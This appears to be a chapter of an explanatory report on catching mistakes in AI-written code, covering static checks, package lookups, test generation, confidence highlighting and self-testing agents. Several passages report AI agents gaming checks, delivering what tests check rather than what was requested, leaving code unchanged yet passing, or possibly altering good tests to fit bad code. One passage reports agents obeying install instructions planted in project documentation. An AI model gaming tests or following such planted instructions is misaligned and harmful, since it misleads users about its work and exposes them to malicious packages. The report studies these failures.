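The 58% is probably the most worrying figure. A reviewer who understands the intent but not the details is likely to approve a line that has the right purpose and a wrong argument. Larger pull requests make this worse. 67% of respondents said that pull requests had grown, and 45% called the capacity to review them the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Having an agent review its own code adds a check, but the agent may make the same mistake in the review as it did in the code. 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what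 an AI review tool flags, which helps with false alarms but not with mistakes the tool misses.

Weaker review should lead to more repairs later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for them in pull requests at a large company. After a pull request with an AI label, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week than after other pull requests. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the people using AI were mostly just busier. The estimated excess of fixes over features was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

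This is some evidence against the fear that AI-written code adds many bugs to projects. It is weak evidence about silent mistakes, because bugs that go unnoticed don't get fixed, and the study could not link a fix to the change that caused the problem. Only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach live systems, so few companies could answer the question from their own records.

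In its survey, LeadDev also asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system adds it to the project. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. The first answer is close to the assistants' terms, but in this case the person responsible may not have read any of the code.

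## From 2022: automatic checks before the code runs

Automatic checks can go over every line that a model writes, including the lines nobody reads. Suppose someone asks an assistant to take the first table in report.pdf, remove duplicate rows and add the remaining rows to the end of totals.csv. The assistant answers with an install command and a program:

```
pip install tabula
```

```
import tabula

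table = tabula.read_pdf('report.pdf')[0]
table = table.remove_duplicates()
table.to_csv('totals.csv')
```

This answer has a doubtful package, an invented method and a missing argument. As described earlier, the program needs `tabula-py`, and `pip install tabula` fetches a different package. A method is a function that belongs to an object, and pandas tables have a method called `drop_duplicates` but none called `remove_duplicates`. The last line needs `mode='a'`. Without it, pandas replaces everything in totals.csv with the new table. (The user would probably also want `header=False`, so that the column names don't appear twice.)

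These are the available checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | `tabula` | `remove_duplicates` | Missing `mode='a'` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Name lookup | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Type checking | Misses | Catches, if it can infer the type of `table` | Misses |
| Registry lookup | Misses | – | – |
| Publisher lookup | May catch | – | – |
| Documentation | Catches, if the check covers install commands | Catches, if it can infer the type of `table` | Misses |
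| Test that starts with rows in totals.csv | Catches, but only after installation | Catches | Catches |
| Plain run in an isolated environment | Catches, but only after installation | Catches | Misses |

### Names and types

Every line is valid Python syntax. A name lookup, which checks that a program defines or imports each name it uses, also finds no errors, because the program imports `tabula` and defines `table`. But `remove_duplicates` comes after a dot, so whether it exists depends on the type of `table`, which a type checker such as Mypy or Pyright is designed to work out.

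Java programmers usually declare a variable's type. Python is a dynamic language, in which the same variable can hold a number on one line and a table on the next, so the checker has to infer the type. Here the inferred type depends on what the PDF library declares that `read_pdf` returns. If the library declares nothing, the type is unknown and the checker allows a call to any method.

Some types also depend on the data. In pandas, selecting one column gives a different kind of object from selecting two, and code can refer to a column called "price" as `table.price`. Without the file, a checker can't always tell whether such a name is a column or a mistake. Type declarations can also be too vague. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give the example of `np.random.choice`, which picks random items from a one-dimensional list. Code written by a model passed it a list of pairs, and the type checkers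 reported no error because the declaration doesn't specify dimensions.

An April 2026 study tested static checking tools on answers from six models to three sets of Python problems. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used library features that do not exist. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of these hallucinations, depending on the model and the problems.

The upper figure is flattering, because a tool can flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore inspected 200 hallucinations from each set of problems by hand. The table gives the results for Mypy and Pyright together, in percent:

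| Problems | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

The last column gives the estimated ceiling for any static check. Better tracking of types through a program would close part of the gap between current checks and that ceiling. Cases above the ceiling depend on the input data or on what an ambiguous request meant, so inspecting the code can't settle them. The error rates are out of date because they come from old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The ceiling may be less outdated, since it depends largely on Python and the problems used.

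False alarms are a problem too. On ODEX, only 43% of the GPT-4 answers that Pyright flagged contained an error of any kind.

Detecting mistakes also did not ensure that a model could fix them. When the researchers gave Pyright's warnings to the model o3-mini and asked it to fix GPT-4's faulty answers on DS-1000, the share of programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Without any static tool, o3-mini did slightly better, with 85.3% running and 49.3% correct. Most of the programs that ran only after repair were still wrong but no longer gave an error message.

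### Who published the package

A registry lookup does not flag `tabula`, because PyPI has a package by that name. A publisher lookup, such as the classifier by Raj and Sahu, also checks who maintains the package. A hand-written rule that used only the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link worked as well as their classifier. The rule takes little work to apply, but an attacker could presumably add a link and a second maintainer easily.

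The assistant's description of a package is no substitute for checking that the package exists. In one of Dasu and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M3 described the nonexistent npm package `@secure-io/sanitize` as a Microsoft library, and a reader who believed that would have little reason to look it up.

Asking a model to try again after a lookup has flagged a name helps only a little. In Raj and Sahu's experiment, a small model had to retry 114 of 300 requests and gave a clean answer to 28 of those 114. A larger model from the same family solved only 14 of the 85 failures it received. Zheng and colleagues found that asking models to revise their own answers did not reliably reduce the number of invented Rust packages.

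All these lookups must happen before installation. According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), agents follow install instructions in project documentation without questioning the package's name, source or version. Yet the same models recognised the attacks when asked to look for them. A short security instruction, together with a program that checked every package before it was installed, prevented most of the harm.

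### Comparing code with the documentation

Documentation can supply information that a type checker lacks. Hallucination Inspector, a tool by Tileria and colleagues, first builds a table of every class, method and constant in the official Android documentation. It then parses the generated code and follows each chain of calls from left to right. At each step it checks that the object has the method, then looks up the method's return type to get the type of the next object. A similar tool for Python would look up `read_pdf`, determine that `table` is a pandas table, and fail to find `remove_duplicates` among its methods.

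The tool gave no false alarms on the 51 Android migrations described earlier. It found 73% of the hallucinations from Qwen2.5 and 90% of those from Codestral. GPT-5-mini, judging the same code, found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its warnings were wrong. A warning from GPT-5-mini counted only if its explanation was also right.

The tool mostly missed calls where the method's name was real but the arguments did not fit. The test was also small, and it used Java, where declared types make the chains easier to follow.

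The documentation helps with the missing `mode='a'` only if someone already suspects that line. The `mode` argument is optional and defaults to `'w'`, so the call is valid without it, and an automatic comparison with the documentation finds no error.

### Tests from the request

As in the earlier f.txt example, a test can catch the missing argument if the file already has something in it. Most users don't write such tests, so researchers have had models write them.

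In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each exercise. Any of the tests could be wrong. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, then returns a program from the highest-scoring group.

One exercise asked whether all numbers in a list are below a limit:

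| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 218 | 13,298 |
| Also accepts numbers equal to the limit | 30 | 226 | 6,780 |

The wrong programs passed more tests, but twice as many programs shared the right behaviour. With OpenAI's strongest Codex model of the time, choosing programs with CodeT raised the share of solved HumanEval problems from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs only by their outputs, as AlphaCode did, gave 55.1%. CodeT helped much less on hard contest problems, raising the share solved from 0.7% to 2.1% on one set.

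Like AlphaCode's grouping, the method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. That assumption fails when the model misreads a request, because the same misreading can shape both the programs and the tests. Another exercise asked for a list in ascending order if the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The intended sum is the first value plus the last, but the model often added up all the values. For `[1, 3, 4]`, the intended sum is 5, so the right answer is `[1, 3, 4]`. The total of all the values is 8, so a test based on the misreading would require `[4, 3, 1]`. The group with the misreading ranked first, with four programs against three.

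With a weaker Codex model, CodeT chose a wrong program in 53 of the 164 problems even though a correct one was available. The researchers attributed about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, overlooked special cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that asks the user instead. It looks for a test on which the candidate programs disagree and shows it to the user, who accepts or rejects it. It then discards the programs that contradict the answer. In the example, the question could be whether totals.csv should contain only the new rows afterwards. The user can answer that without knowing anything about pandas.

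TiCoder's first question contained a test that matched the intent for 73% of the HumanEval problems, and ten questions were enough for 96%. With two answers from the user, it solved more of these problems than CodeT. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) adds a version in which the user can also supply the correct output. *Intent Formalization* (2026) summarises a trial in which 15 professional developers judged generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The trial was small, but TiCoder is one of the few checks that adds information the model did not have. It still depends on the candidate programs disagreeing, so if they all replace the file, nothing prompts TiCoder to ask about it.

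### Tests written after the code

Assistants often write the program first and the tests afterwards, in the same conversation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well such tests detect faults. They collected programs that ran without errors but gave wrong results, preferring those that failed only a few of the existing tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote new tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone in a fresh conversation.

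Once a model had the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not help. The share of lines that the tests ran did not explain the difference, since it was above 95% on average for both kinds of test. In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered the fault less often, yet they caught more faults overall. This suggests that the tests written after the code had the wrong expected results. In the example, such a test would run the program and confirm that totals.csv contains the new table.

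*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar effect. When models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Reasoning models were more likely than others to write tests that matched the buggy behavior.

Writing the tests first is clearly better, but in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment those tests also missed three-quarters of the faults. The experiment selected hard-to-find faults, so this rate is higher than it would be in ordinary use, but users are also least likely to notice these faults.

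### The model's own confidence

Without a good test, a programmer could still use a hint about which lines to read. A token that the model gave a low probability might be a warning. This works well only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that lines with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tested this on code from GPT-4o. Stronger models repaired the faulty programs with as few changes as possible, and every line that needed a change counted as wrong. The researchers compared each line's confidence with this outcome:

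```
B     = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²
B_ref = q × (1 − q)
skill = (B_ref − B) / B_ref
```

Here p_i is the confidence in line i, and o_i is 1 if the line is right and 0 if it is wrong. The share of right lines is q, and B_ref is the error from giving every line the same confidence, q. If 80% of the lines are right, for example, B_ref is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than giving every line the same confidence, and a negative value is worse. These are the results for single lines, before and after a simple correction for general over- or underconfidence:

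| Source of the confidence | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Agreement among several answers | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| A model's rating of each line | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| A trained probe | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal vectors as input and learns from examples of wrong lines. It worked even with vectors from a model of only half a billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-4o. But when the researchers trained it on short exercises and tested it on functions from real projects, its skill fell to 0.06, or 0.08 after the correction.

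Token probabilities are a poor guide to errors, partly because they depend on how many continuations are plausible. A new variable can have dozens of good names, so each gets a low probability. But most programs that call `to_csv` presumably write a new file, so the model can assign a probability near 1 to a bracket that closes the call before a needed argument. A missing argument also has no token to highlight.

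*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested such highlights on 30 programmers. Each person corrected three programs from Codex, one without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with the tokens people were most likely to edit highlighted. In one program, the probability highlights marked the function's name, which was correct, while the edit highlights marked a `1` that should have been `-1`.

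People took 9.3 minutes on average without highlights, 9.6 with the probability highlights and 8.6 with the edit highlights. The difference between the two kinds of highlight was statistically significant, but the difference between edit highlights and none was only marginally significant. Their programs passed 38% of the tests without highlights, 30% with the probability highlights and 50% with the edit highlights, but these differences could be due to chance.

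The edit highlights came from other programmers who had already corrected the same programs, so they were close to an answer key. The experiment shows that good highlights can save time, but not whether anyone can produce them for new code. In one exercise, changing only the highlighted tokens made the program pass the tests, but it still handled a rare case incorrectly.

### Whether running the code is enough

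In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that invented methods are the least harmful mistakes a model can make in code, because running the code exposes them at once and the user or the model can then fix them. He sees the real danger in mistakes that no compiler or interpreter reports. In *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, a reply published the following week, Krycho identifies that warning as a key part of the argument.

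The argument holds for silent errors. Once someone has corrected the package and the method, the example finishes and replaces totals.csv without a message. Willison does not claim that a clean run proves anything more, and tells programmers to try out the code themselves, however good it looks.

The argument fails for packages because an attacker can register an invented name. Willison counts invented libraries among the mistakes that running the code exposes, but if an attacker has done so, there may be no error, and installing the package can be enough to cause harm.

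Destructive commands are a further exception. Suppose a model writes these two lines to refresh a backup:

```
shutil.rmtree('backup')
shutil.copy_folder('data', 'backup')
```

The first line deletes the old backup. The second calls an invented function (the real one is `copytree`), so Python stops with an error. The mistake is obvious, and easy to fix if the original data is intact, but the user has no backup until it is fixed. Calling an invented function is harmless only if nothing irreversible happens before the call. Some errors like this also stay hidden for a long time, such as the earlier `timedelta(year=1)`.

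An isolated environment removes much of this danger. The user or the agent runs the program on copies of the files, in a separate system without passwords or network access. If the program deletes the backup, it deletes only a copy, and a malicious package has little to steal. Installing packages normally requires a network connection, so somebody has to allow that step or prepare the packages in advance. Isolation does not reveal silent errors. The program still replaces the copy of totals.csv without warning, so the user has to compare it with the original before running the program on the real file.

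### Agents that test their own code

Coding agents run many of these checks themselves. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which the agent receives a static checker's output after each edit and can run the tests. In the example, an agent would get an error for `read_pdf`, then one for `remove_duplicates`, and could correct both without the user seeing either error.

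Even very small models can use the results of running code to repair it. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested models with one to three billion parameters. Repair rates were high for undefined names and syntax errors, but low when a test only reported a wrong result, such as 3 instead of 5. An error message for an undefined name gives the line and the cause, while a wrong result gives neither. Repeated revision did more harm than good unless the system stopped once the code passed.

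Larger models can repair many logical mistakes when told that a program contains one. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a model repaired between 74% and 86% of the logical bugs that researchers had planted in Java programs, depending on the feedback. The simplest feedback worked best, ahead of test results. Some repairs introduced new compilation errors, but an agent would at least detect those. The harder problem for an agent is therefore to detect logical mistakes in programs that run.

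Agents often make little use of what they learn from running the code. According to *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), commercial agents changed the code after running it in only 49.2% of repair tasks (67.5% for Claude Code and 31.0% for OpenAI's Codex agent). Some of the other runs may have had nothing to correct, but agents often failed to fix errors that a run did reveal.

The tests are a weak point too, since the agent usually writes them itself. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found that many generated tests expected the wrong result, and *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that such a test can misdirect a repair. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) addresses this by using CodeT's agreement method to discard doubtful tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) has the agent write tests before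 the code and lets it revise either one after a failure. The agent can then correct a bad test, but it could also change a good test to match bad code.

Tests written by people can also miss errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced 212 changes in open-source projects with generated ones and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's version passed in 124 cases, but manual inspection showed that passing changes could still be incorrect. Some fixed only part of the problem, and in others the model had changed nothing. According to the subtitle of *Building to the Test* (2026), agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested".

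*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) provides the clearest recent figures on silent errors. Agents wrote programs to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Of the programs that ran, 64.8% gave a wrong answer in the weakest of four setups and 20.7% did in the best. Agents with better setups rarely selected the wrong data, but they still returned results in the wrong units or shape.

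One setup let agents repair a failed program using the error message. All 20 repaired programs then ran, and 14 gave exactly the right answer. The other six were arguably worse for the user than before, because they now returned wrong statistics instead of an error. Another setup had the agent try again without the message. Of 15 attempts, 13 ran and 10 were right, so the error message made little difference to how often the agent was right.
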